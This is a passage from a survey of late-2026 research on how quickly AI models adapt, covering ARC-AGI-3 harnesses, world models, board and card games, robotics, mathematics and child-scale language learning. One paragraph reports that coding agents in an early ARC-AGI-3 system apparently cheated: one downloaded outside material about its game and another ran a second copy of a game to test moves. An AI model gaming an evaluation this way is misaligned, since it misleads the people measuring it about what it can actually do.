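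*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an early system of this kind, built around OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The system gave Codex templates for the simulator and planner, programs for checking them, and repeated prompts to simplify the code, as a rough substitute for minimum description length. It scored 58.12% and finished 15 of the 25 public games with GPT-5.5, compared with 41.29% and eight games with GPT-5.4.

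GPT-5.5 had scored only 0.43% in ARC Prize's official test, but that test used harder games. Besides code, Rodionov's system also added files, a longer memory and a carefully designed procedure. These tools also made cheating easier. In an earlier version, one agent appears to have downloaded outside material about the game it was playing, and another apparently started a second copy of a game to try out moves. Rodionov blocked both methods and discarded the old results.

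### Four versions of one agent

Rodionov then tested the parts of the design in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) by comparing four versions. In the text version, the agent only had to maintain a written description of the game. In the code version, it also had to maintain a runnable model and planning code. The simplification version also regularly prompted the agent to simplify that code. The checked version added fixed templates, programs for replaying past moves, and an instruction to reproduce every recorded screen exactly.

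Each version played each public game once with two models at two levels of reasoning effort. These are the average scores:

| Model and effort | Text | Code | Code, simplified | Code, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

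The choice of model mattered most. On average across the four versions, moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 added about 24 points, and raising the effort added about 14. With the same model and effort, the best and worst versions differed by 5 to 14 points.

Checked code scored highest every time, but it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many price-weighted tokens as the text version. Requiring code without the checks helped in only one of the four settings, and it lowered the score both times with GPT-5.5. Maintaining a simulator takes effort that the agent could spend on the game.

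With only one run per game, the smaller differences may be due to chance. Each game is worth four points of the average. In the bottom row, the checked version scored 4.8% on the game r11l, which it had played perfectly in another setting. A perfect score there would have raised its average from 74.8% to 78.6%. The checked version also received templates and helper programs that the others lacked, so its lead may not come from the checking alone.

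A later comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol weakened the case for requiring an executable model. At maximum effort, the text version finished all 183 levels with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. It scored 96.0%, compared with 98.8% for the checked version, which used more than three times as many tokens. At the next lower effort level, the checked version still finished every level, while the text version left five unfinished.

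However, the text version could still run Python at any time, and could even write a simulator. Rodionov had removed only the requirement to maintain one. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-5.6 Sol could finish the public games without being told to keep an executable model, but it doesn't compare playing with code to playing without it.

### A wrong program can be worse than notes

Zeng and colleagues came closer to comparing code with prose. Their system, Schema, lets the model decide when to revise its program, replay the history, search for a plan or act. They removed one part at a time and tested each version with Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that take people the most actions:

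| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No replay of past moves | 62.3% |
| No search for plans | 59.2% |
| Prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No stop after a wrong prediction | 52.4% |

Replacing the program with prose lowered the score by 14 points. But the replay and search tools can't run on prose, so this drop measures the combined value of the program and its tools. With ten games, 14 points is also equivalent to less than one and a half games.

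The last row shows the danger of relying too much on a program. On one level of ls20, the agent planned 43 moves on the assumption that refuelling stations were reusable. The first move already contradicted its program, because the station it had just left disappeared. This version had no automatic stop, so the agent carried out the other 42 moves, returned to where the station had been and ran out of energy. On average, this version did worse than the one with only prose, which fits Rodionov's finding that unchecked code can lower the score.

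A program may also matter less when the model reasons for longer. Zeng and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on the 21 public games of DiG-bench, a set of text games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. At medium reasoning effort, Astra won an average of 8.7 games with a basic harness and 19.3 with Schema. At maximum effort, it won 18.0 and 20.3. Astra is unlikely to have seen these games in training, because its training data ends in April 2026 and DiG-bench appeared that August.

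### Remembering the game

OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest evidence that memory matters by itself. Keeping the model's reasoning and summarising old moves raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, although neither change let it run code. The official harness had dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, or about 40 screens at one character per cell. With both changes, the model also produced a sixth as much output, partly because it thought for less time before each move.

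OpenAI reported only the combined effect. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, tried to separate the parts using Gemini 3.8 Flash and four public games on which ARC Prize's two harnesses had given very different scores:

| What the harness did | Average score |
|---|---|
| Dropped old moves, invited the model to take notes | 9.2% |
| Summarised old moves, invited notes | 63.1% |
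| Summarised old moves, did not invite notes | 36.3% |
| Summarised old moves, kept hidden reasoning, did not invite notes | 71.8% |

Summaries with notes did better than deletion in all four games. The other differences are less certain, because the table has only one run per game, and two runs of the same setup on one game scored 58% and 18%.

Another of Lencevicius's experiments helps explain why forgetting hurts performance so much. A small model, GPT-6 Luna, had to use a fact from earlier in a task. With the full history, it succeeded in all 200 trials. With a shortened history, it succeeded every time if it could look the fact up again, but only 15 times if it couldn't. A game player can often return to an earlier screen, but it can't look up a conclusion it drew from 30 moves unless it saved that conclusion.

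*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) saves every screen, action and result in a text file, which the model can search with programs it writes. On the public games, with a limit of 500 actions per game, the same coding agents scored an average of 18 points higher with the file than without it.

The results for GPT-5.5 show how much coding tools and a complete log depend on each other. The model scored 24.0% with its usual coding tools but no complete log, and 23.1% with the log but only a tool for reading files. Text search raised the second score to 27.2%, Python to 38.3%, and tools for writing and editing files to 41.2%. The logs could exceed 300,000 lines, too many for the model to read in full, so it needed code to find the relevant parts.

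The benefit did not depend on keeping a finished simulator. When the researchers wiped the agent's files other than the log after every call, the score barely changed, from 41.2% to 40.7%, though code from earlier turns could remain in its context. Without the log, wiping the files lowered the score by about four points. Still, the agent sometimes wrote a world model without being asked. In m0r0, a maze game in which the player moves two blocks together, it wrote code for the rules and searched for routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% without the log.

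### What people designed

Some of the gain comes from people telling the model how to investigate. Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, built a system that writes and checks a world model but also tracks which experiments are worth doing. For each combination of action, type of object and situation, it calculates a priority:

```
priority = 1 - (times the most common result occurred) / (1 + tries)
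```

An action tried once has a priority of 0.5. After nine tries with the same result, its priority falls to 0.1. If five of the nine tries have one result and four have another, its priority is 0.5. In a deterministic game, mixed results mean the agent has overlooked some difference between the situations.

Using Claude Opus 4.8, the system scored 78.4% with this guidance and 58.2% without it. In nine games where the two versions completed different numbers of levels, the guided agent found 920 distinct effects and the unguided agent found 449. Both wrote programs that covered more than 96% of the effects they had found, so the unguided agent could write the code but hadn't gathered enough evidence.

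With GPT-5.5, OPINE-World reached 84.3%. It also keeps plain-language notes on ideas too uncertain to program. When Courtis and colleagues removed these notes in a test on five games, the agent needed more actions and tokens per level while learning.

Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, measured the value of human design that added no new facts about the games by comparing the scores of a general coding agent and a specialised agent, an updated version of the earlier text agent. The general agent also handled mazes and command-line tasks without modification. The specialised agent sorted its observations by level and attempt, had to maintain a written model, and relied on a script to restart lost levels.

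With GPT-5.5 at high effort, the specialised agent scored 53.2% and the general agent scored 27.6%. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, they scored 97.9% and 89.6%, so the specialised agent's lead shrank from 26 points to 8. With GPT-5.5, the specialised agent also used almost seven times as many tokens as the general one, so extra computing may explain part of its lead.

Even minor decisions made a difference. Rodionov first improved the general agent by telling it to stop and report whenever it was unsure, even though the only reply was an automated reminder to continue. Letting a script handle restarts then closed between 34% and 60% of the remaining gap, depending on the model and effort. The script added no knowledge, since the agent already had instructions on when to restart.

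Two general setups can also score very differently. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, Codex scored 62.3% in Zeng and colleagues' comparison, while Rodionov's general agent, which also uses Codex, scored 89.6%. Prompts, action limits and the way the agent receives the screens could all contribute to this gap. It is therefore risky to credit executable world models with the whole difference between one group's system and another group's baseline.

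### Is Astra's shorthand a program?

GPT-6 Astra could not run code in ARC Prize's own harnesses, but it wrote its notes in a compact notation of its own. One plan for the game s5i5 reads `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, where 8 and 10 are the colours of parts whose length the player can change. Another note lists where to click for each operation, such as `rotate=(49,18)`. In wa30, Astra recorded the turn, the player's position and direction, and what the player was carrying.

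Like a program, the plan is an ordered list of exact operations, and a short script could probably use the list of controls to turn it into clicks. No software ran it, so Astra had to predict the effects in its own reasoning, without the independent check that makes an executable world model useful. ARC Prize calls the notation algebraic shorthand and distinguishes it from a full programming language. The plan counts as program synthesis in Chollet's broad sense, which treats written reasoning as a program, but not in the stricter sense of producing code that a computer can test.

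Astra also needed more than the notation to reach its best score. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter but 62.7% with the Standard harness, which suggests that the notes left out information it needed. Because the games were semi-private and Astra had no code interpreter, the 99.9% score is also the best evidence that a model can play unfamiliar games almost perfectly without running a program.

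Astra did have an interpreter in a separate test with PRO-LONG, and used it extensively. In the maze game tu93, it first wrote a program to find routes, then others for combat and moving patrols, and one to compare its predictions with what happened. These programs resemble the tools that Rodionov and Zeng and colleagues designed for earlier models, but Astra chose and built its own for each game.

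### Which harness is fair?

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the organisation thinks a future general AI should be able to solve the games through that interface. OpenAI replied that a test always measures the settings along with the model, and that the settings should match those people use in real products. It recommended its own newer interface, so it had a commercial interest in both the argument and the higher score.

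Chollet accepted part of this in a reply reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but considered general-purpose settings fair if their developers hadn't made them for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer could use them. He accepted that companies might then use different settings, as long as they reported the settings and the cost. OpenAI's 38.3% was on the public games and Claude Opus 5's 30.2% was on the harder semi-private ones, though The Decoder presented the first score as beating the second.

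The case against custom harnesses is that they can suit some games much better than others. In an example from ARC Prize's launch paper for ARC-AGI-3, a model using a harness from Duke University scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another. PRO-LONG also comes from Duke, which ARC Prize describes as an early testing partner, so the harness may have been a forerunner of PRO-LONG.

Chollet's rule does not exclude code, and it can be hard to apply. For example, Rodionov's general agent has no instructions specific to ARC-AGI-3 and works on other tasks, but he made it by simplifying an agent built for these games, and he used the same games to develop its stop-and-report instruction.

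OpenAI's argument is strongest on memory. The people in ARC Prize's tests could remember what they were thinking a move earlier, so a harness that deletes a model's reasoning imposes a handicap that they didn't have. The argument is weaker for code because, as ARC Prize points out, the human players had no interpreter or scratchpad. A fair human baseline for systems that write programs would come from people who could use a computer while they played.

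## Does fast adaptation carry over to tasks outside puzzles and games?

The ARC-AGI tests use small grids, and software can immediately check whether a grid is correct or a level is complete. A system that does well on them might still be slow to learn to play a board game with a long rulebook or put a plate in a dishwasher. The best models of late 2026 can learn some tasks like these from a few tries, but their results vary much more than their ARC-AGI scores.

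### Learning a board game by playing it

In Earthborne Rangers, a mostly card-based board game, the player explores a wilderness and completes objectives. The game is obscure enough that a model is unlikely to have learned good strategies in training. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a test in which a model plays the game's opening segment ten times. The model gets the rulebook and can keep notes, but it has to discover which achievements count towards the 21 objectives. The first eight games are practice, and the model's score is the better of the last two. The objectives are definite events, such as completed missions, so nobody has to judge how well the model played.

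At first, models showed almost no sign of learning. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported on 1 July that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played 30 games in a row without improving. All three completed far fewer objectives than an experienced player, who completed 20.

Their main mistake was to take too much fatigue, the game's version of damage. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty:

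| Player | Cards lost to fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |

These figures fit a 24-card deck that loses one card each round in addition to the 0.6 or 2.1, since 24 / (1 + 0.6) = 15 and 24 / (1 + 2.1) = 7.7. The models therefore had about half as many rounds as the expert to complete objectives. They also experimented little. The game has 32 broad types of deck, and the strongest may score twice as much as the weakest, but each model used a single type in at least half of its practice games. An experienced player's advice added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a more detailed guide later helped more.

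GPT-6 Astra did much better in September. Epoch AI had asked 15 people to play under similar conditions, and 13 finished. Leading models now score above the median person on average and occasionally match the best. Part of Astra's improvement came from a card that let it avoid most problems with fatigue and travel. The best human player also exploited this card, but earlier models had used it without discovering how powerful it was. Epoch AI then banned the card to measure learning across the whole game. Finding such a trick in an unfamiliar game is still a form of adaptation, but the score doesn't show whether Astra found it through practice or noticed it when first reading the card.

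To separate learning from initial skill, Epoch AI compares a model's result after eight practice games with its result when it has only two games and must score well immediately. In July, the difference was around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three. This is direct evidence that models can learn a complicated task from a few long attempts. The gains are still modest, and models did little better in runs of 18 games than in runs of ten.

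### Old knowledge in a new game

Slay the Spire 2 is a card game in which the player builds a deck while fighting a series of enemies. It has both new characters and characters from the first game, which allows a rough comparison of how a model plays with unfamiliar and familiar rules. In *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2*, Claude Opus first played the Necrobinder, a new character, and kept misunderstanding when an effect called doom would kill an enemy. It could save notes in a knowledge base, but it never recorded its confusion or planned an experiment to resolve it.

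Opus played noticeably better as the Ironclad, a character from the first game. It beat the first act and got deep into the second. Its training data probably included years of discussion of the Ironclad's cards. But the Ironclad is also simpler to play, so familiarity may not explain all the improvement.

*How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports results on both games from Epoch AI's SpireClimb test. Leading models could barely win a few months earlier, but now win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. A specialised system can do better with far more practice. AlphaDefect, which learns by reinforcement and looks ahead before it acts, wins 80% of its games at a very hard setting of the sequel after 14.2 billion decisions (Kaneko, 2026, *『Slay the Spire 2』の超難関アセンション10を「80％クリアできるAI」が誕生。142億回の決断と“先読み”で、猛者の領域に*). If a game takes 1,000 decisions,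 that is about 14 million games. AlphaDefect is therefore evidence that a machine can master the game, but not that it can learn it quickly.

A win rate would not have revealed that Opus misunderstood doom. AutumnBench, which *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) introduces, tests an agent's understanding more directly. The agent first interacts with a small grid world, such as a simulation of plant growth or a strategy game like Nim. It then faces one of three kinds of problem:

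- It sees a recording with parts hidden, and picks the missing part of the last frame from six options.
- It gets a target pattern for part of the grid, and has to plan actions that produce it.
- It has to detect a change in the environment.

Memorising a series of winning moves would be little help with these 129 problems. The planning problems also resemble giving a Frostbite player a new goal, because the agent has to use what it learned for a purpose it didn't know about while exploring. But the worlds are small grids, so they are closer to ARC-AGI-3 than to a commercial game.

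### An hour to write a StarCraft player

Some tasks require a much longer program than a grid puzzle does. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gives a language model one hour to write a program that plays StarCraft: Brood War, a war game in which both sides act continuously. The model can test its program in practice games and revise it. The program then plays against programs that people wrote, and its score is the share of games it wins.

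GPT-6 Astra ranked first, but its programs won only 7% of their games against the three strongest human-written opponents, partly because of the time limit. McPheeters also found that the best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against strong opponents. The models may have learned from this practice, but it is also possible that better models chose harder opponents.

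The models were already familiar with the game and the programming language. They wrote in C++, which is widely used, whereas one of CL-bench's documents contains an invented language. Only the program itself was new, so the test is better evidence about program synthesis than about learning unfamiliar rules.

### Teaching a robot with a few demonstrations

Robots often learn a task from demonstrations. A person steers the robot through the task by remote control, and a neural network called a policy learns to turn camera images into similar movements. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist says that people give these demonstrations hundreds of times for a task.

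In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) measured how many demonstrations a robot needs to learn a simple task. A low-cost arm had 30 seconds to put a green ball in a basket while ignoring two red ones. The objects stayed the same, and trials differed mainly in where the balls lay. A policy called ACT, which learned the task from scratch, succeeded in 1 of 40 trials after 12 demonstrations and 37 of 40 after 100. Another policy, π0.5, had already trained on data from many robots. It succeeded in 16 of 40 trials after 12 demonstrations and 28 of 40 after 25, then stayed near 70% with more demonstrations.

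Demonstrations averaged 17 seconds, so 12 take less than three and a half minutes and 100 take about 28 minutes. Earlier training helped most when there were few demonstrations, but its benefit depended on how Cowling adapted the policy. With LoRA, which many grid-puzzle systems use for test-time training, π0.5 succeeded in 4 of 110 trials. It succeeded in 130 of 200 when Cowling retrained the entire part of the network that produces movements.

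Cowling used the same number of training steps regardless of the number of demonstrations, so the levelling-off at 70% may be due to too little training rather than a limit of the policy. Small differences in success rate are also unreliable, because two tests of the same trained policy differed by an average of two successes in ten.

### Language models as robot drivers

A general-purpose language model can also control a robot by writing and running code, without demonstrations of the task. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test of this on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The model gets five practice episodes for each task and may keep only the notes and code it writes. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting, layouts and details, such as a different melody to play on a toy piano. Success is defined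 by specific physical results, such as getting at least 150 ml of water through a coffee dripper with no more than 5% spilled.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for GPT-6.2 Sol. It succeeded every time at playing the piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher in 90 episodes, and they put no laundry in the washing machine.

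Astra could use its skills in rooms it had not seen, but the total of 61 doesn't show how much it learned from the practice episodes. For example, it already knew how to add, so for the abacus it only had to learn how to move the beads with this robot's hands. Loading laundry requires little reasoning but a lot of control over soft objects, and no model learned it from five practice episodes.

The models score closer together on the same firm's test with physical robot arms. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79, GPT-6.2 Sol 78 and Fable 5.2 75, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the firm was already preparing harder tasks. In another test, Ember-0, real two-armed robots attempt 16 tasks 30 times each, and people label the results. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of trials, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, as 量子位's *GPT-6.2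 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports. It was also the first model to unfold a T-shirt; the 143 earlier attempts had all failed.

The evaluation company Playground reports in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) that by November, general-purpose language models held the top two places in a ranking of robot policies, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. It also notes that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. In a simulated test of slightly older models, four language models beat specialised policies at following instructions and spatial understanding, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. But all four did worse than a specialised policy called Paimon at complex movements such as opening doors and pouring.

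Results also depend on how much of the movement a model has to control. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* found that models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to move. Part of the skill there comes from the controller's long training, even if the language model adapts to the new task within a few tries.

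### Is solving an open problem adaptation?

AI's most striking recent successes are in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that within a few months, AI systems and people relying heavily on them solved dozens of open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with internal Claude models.

These results avoid one doubt about ARC-AGI scores, because a model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had found. But they are weak evidence of few-shot learning, because an open problem comes fully stated and the model doesn't have to infer the task from examples. The model also starts with extensive relevant knowledge from published mathematics.

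A model can also spend a long time on each problem and fail at most of them. OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and, on 6 October 2026, released results on 372 of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the results are full solutions and another 27% solve special cases. The full solutions amount to about 6% of the problems posed. Each result took about three hours of computing on average, and 42% of the results came with a complete proof that the proof-checking program Lean can verify.

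Mathematics provides better evidence that models can combine known methods in new ways. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. OpenAI's model used it to solve two problems that Sauer considered as different as could be. The trick was already known, but the model had to recognise where it would work and build the rest of each proof around it. This is close to what Chollet means by recombining knowledge to make a new program, though on a far larger scale than in a grid puzzle.

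### Do models need domain knowledge and exact feedback?

Chollet and colleagues argued that relevant knowledge and verifiable feedback are enough for reliable automation, which leaves open whether AI can succeed at tasks that lack either one. But they also made the stronger claim that the models' reasoning depends on their knowledge in a way that human reasoning does not.

The StarCraft test counts against the first claim, at least over a single hour. The game is well known and every practice game ends in a clear win or loss, yet the best model's programs nearly always lost to the strongest human-written ones. A defender of the claim could reply that the models lacked the right knowledge or needed more time. The dishwasher task raises the same problem, because models know what a dishwasher is for and how people load one, but not how to make a particular robot hand release a plate in a rack.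 Unless someone specifies in advance how much knowledge is enough, any failure can be blamed on a lack of knowledge, and the claim cannot be tested.

There is good evidence that knowledge helps. Opus played better with a familiar character, and 新智元 describes a model that recognised a cooking pot but gripped it badly. When instructed to hold the handles, the model lifted the pot with both hands. But models can still learn when they lack knowledge of a task. Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3's games without instructions, and later models improved at Earthborne Rangers by practising. These models had useful general knowledge, so the results don't show that a machine can reason without any, but they do weaken the idea that a model needs training data that covers the particular task well.

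Exact feedback also helps but isn't always necessary. In the RoboColiseum experiments, researchers stopped giving a model measurements of how far the robot's actual movement differed from the intended one. Success at following instructions fell only from 90% to 80%, but the average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6 and the average time from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes. Memory also helped. The system placed a block correctly in all four layouts tested when it had its history, but in only two when it didn't. In the other two, it kept repeating the same failed movement after picking up the block. Four layouts are too few to measure the size of this effect.

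A model can even improve at a task with no exact measure of success. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how an OpenAI employee gave GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm, some brushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge to copy. Williams found the painting astonishingly good after five iterations. But this is one demonstration by an employee of the model's developer, and the picture still gave the model something definite to compare its work with.

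Many tasks give a system even less to compare its attempts with. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. One plausible reason is that developers can automatically reward a model for a correct proof or a working program, while it may take months to find out whether a business plan is good. The same delay makes it hard for a system to learn from its first few attempts.

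It also makes open-ended ability hard to measure. In an update to an informal research note, a researcher at METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, re-examined a Slay the Spire project that an AI had completed and found moderate problems that the original scoring had missed. Most would take time, close study or an experienced player to notice. In the researcher's experience, AI work often looks good at first and worse on closer inspection, whereas first impressions of human work are more reliable. If this one person's impression is typical, quick reviews overstate how well AI does open-ended work. An agent that checked its own work just as quickly would miss the same faults and would not try again.

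## Do AI systems learn from as little data as people, and keep what they learn?

GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than a typical successful human player on nearly every level of the ARC-AGI-3 games. But a learner that takes few actions may still have needed a great deal of data in earlier training, or a great deal of computation during the task. CompressARC uses no data beyond one puzzle's examples, but it computes for about 20 minutes. Astra needs little experience of a new game, but it has already had a huge amount of training.

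Sample efficiency refers to how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A machine that is more sample-efficient than a person on a new task may not be once earlier training is counted.

### Two hours of Atari

The Atari-playing network DQN learned far more slowly than people. In 2019, Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues introduced a harder test, now called Atari 100k, which allows 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames and the games run at 60 frames a second, so the limit is about 1.9 hours of play per game. A score of 0% matches random play, and 100% matches a human tester who also had about two hours of practice.

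EfficientZero, which Weirui Ye and colleagues published in 2021, had a median score above 100%. It learned to predict the results of its actions and searched through those predictions before each move. In 2023, Max Schwarzer and colleagues reached roughly human level without such a search, using a larger network that trained repeatedly on its stored experience. Both systems started with random weights, so DQN's slowness was not inherent to neural networks. They made up for limited play with extra computation. The results were uneven, and at Frostbite, EfficientZero got only about 5% of the way from random play to the human score.

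Two hours is also a long time to learn a simple game, since people often understand one within minutes. In 2021, Pedro Tsividis and colleagues built an agent called EMPA (the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent) to learn that fast. EMPA writes a game's rules as a small program that specifies how each kind of object moves and what happens when two kinds touch. It seeks out contacts whose results it hasn't learned yet, and runs the program to plan its moves. On 90 Atari-style games, EMPA learned about as efficiently as people did, while the deep reinforcement learning systems in the comparison needed far more play.

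EMPA's advantage came largely from built-in knowledge. It received a list of objects instead of an image, and it described rules in a language designed for games of this type, so it only had to work out which of the expressible rules applied. The coding agents that later wrote executable world models for ARC-AGI-3 used Python instead of a specialized language and had to find the objects in the grid themselves. They relied on knowledge from training on text and code in place of the knowledge that EMPA's designers had built in.

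### A child's words and a model's

Children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, and at most about 30 to 40 million by the age of three, according to Frank (2026) in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) compares 10 to 100 million words in early development with the 1 to 10 trillion used to train many current language models, which is between 10,000 and a million times as many.

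The newest models may use still more data. Patel and Han (2026) mention hundreds of trillions of tokens in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, but only in passing.

The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, tests how much a language model can learn from roughly as many words as a child hears. Its standard tracks allow 100 million or 10 million words, much of it transcribed speech and text suitable for children. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) bases the larger limit on an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or at most 84 million by the age of 12. At Frank's highest rate, a child would pass 100 million soon after turning eight, so the limit is realistic but approximate.

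The best model in the first contest came within about 3% of human performance on a grammar test. The test pairs nearly identical sentences, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", and the model has to give the grammatical one a higher probability. The winning model also had a better overall score than Llama 2, which trained on trillions of words. This is good evidence that a network can learn most of English grammar from the amount of language a child hears.

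However, the winner went through its 100 million words more than 450 times, processing over 45 billion words in total, and children don't get that kind of repetition. The standard tracks now allow only ten passes, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), but they don't limit total computation, so a model can still do more of it on each word. The 2026 contest also has a new track in English, Dutch and Chinese, which tests whether the methods work outside English (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026).

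Small models do worse at meaning than at grammar. Warstadt and colleagues' baseline models scored no better than chance on tests of language understanding until they had extra training for each test. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard between 6 and 36 months of age. The models' grammar improved acceptably with more data, but they gained less on meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained on synthetic text.

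Frank also notes that in-context learning typically appears only after a model has seen vastly more data than a child receives. If so, Astra's ability to learn a game in a few moves depends on the same training set that makes it look inefficient compared with a child.

### Children speed up

Frank's main finding is that children get better at learning words over time. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a handful of times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Frank fitted a model of vocabulary growth to parents' reports on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In this model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to age raised to a power, κ. If every month of experience counted equally, κ would be 1, but the estimates ranged from 10.6 to 13.3.

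Suppose a child has a 10% chance of saying a word at 20 months. By 24 months, the chance would be 12% with a κ of 1, but about 43% with a κ of 10.6.

Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about as much as a three-year-old has heard. Their κ stayed close to 1, so their learning did not accelerate. Children's learning may accelerate because they use the words and grammar they know to work out new words, or because their memory and processing speed improve as they grow, which has no equivalent in a network of fixed size. The study can't separate these explanations, and it relies on parents' reports. The models also used the GPT-2 design from 2019, so the result may not hold for models large enough to learn a new word from context.

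### What genes and senses supply

Counting words leaves out most of what a child experiences. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that vision alone provides as much data as a language model's training text. He estimates that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second. In 16,000 waking hours, roughly the first four years of life, they would carry about 115 terabytes, compared with about 60 terabytes for ten trillion English words at six bytes each.

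Bytes are a poor measure of useful information, though, because one moment's view is usually almost the same as the last. Blind children also learn to talk well without any of this data, so vision can't be the main reason children need so few words. But a transcript leaves out the object a parent is pointing at, which may help explain why the models in *Baby Scale* were weak on meaning.

Adding input other than text did not reliably help in the first BabyLM contest. A system that used both images and text did only slightly better than the baselines. But there were few such entries, and one was undertrained. Warstadt and colleagues concluded that current designs were not good at combining different kinds of input, which leaves open whether the other senses could help.

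People also inherit brains that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, so it may be fairer to compare a model's training with evolution and childhood together. But the genome limits how much knowledge people can inherit. It has about three billion letters, each with four possible values, so it holds about 750 megabytes, and only part of that concerns the brain. That is far too little to store anything like a model's training text, but it is enough for a good learning method and some basic notions, such as that of an object.

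The argument that evolution prepared people to learn is a good response to the claim that they learn from nothing, but it is weaker for recent inventions. Evolution did not prepare anyone for Python, yet people become competent programmers after reading a tiny fraction as much code as a model is trained on.

### Is training becoming more efficient?

Clear evidence shows that developers now get more from each unit of training computation. Patel and Han trained small models with combinations of public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given test score by a factor of 12.0, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

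Most of this improvement came from people choosing and filtering text, not from networks that learn more from the same text. The newer datasets were also much larger, so we can learn little from the result about how much data a model needs. Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, because training them on a small, clean dataset dozens of times works worse than using a larger, messier one.

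OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which its chief scientist published in November 2026, shows a more dramatic change (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39, and one that always gives it 0.5 has a loss of 0.69.

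*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. It found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The typical probability that models gave the correct token therefore rose by about 2% a year before the change and at a rate of about 17% a year after it.

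This doesn't show that the models needed less data. Loss also falls when a developer uses more text, a larger network or more computation, and the record is arranged by date. Raschka would like to see the same results plotted against training computation. To measure data efficiency, researchers would also need to know how much text each model was trained on.

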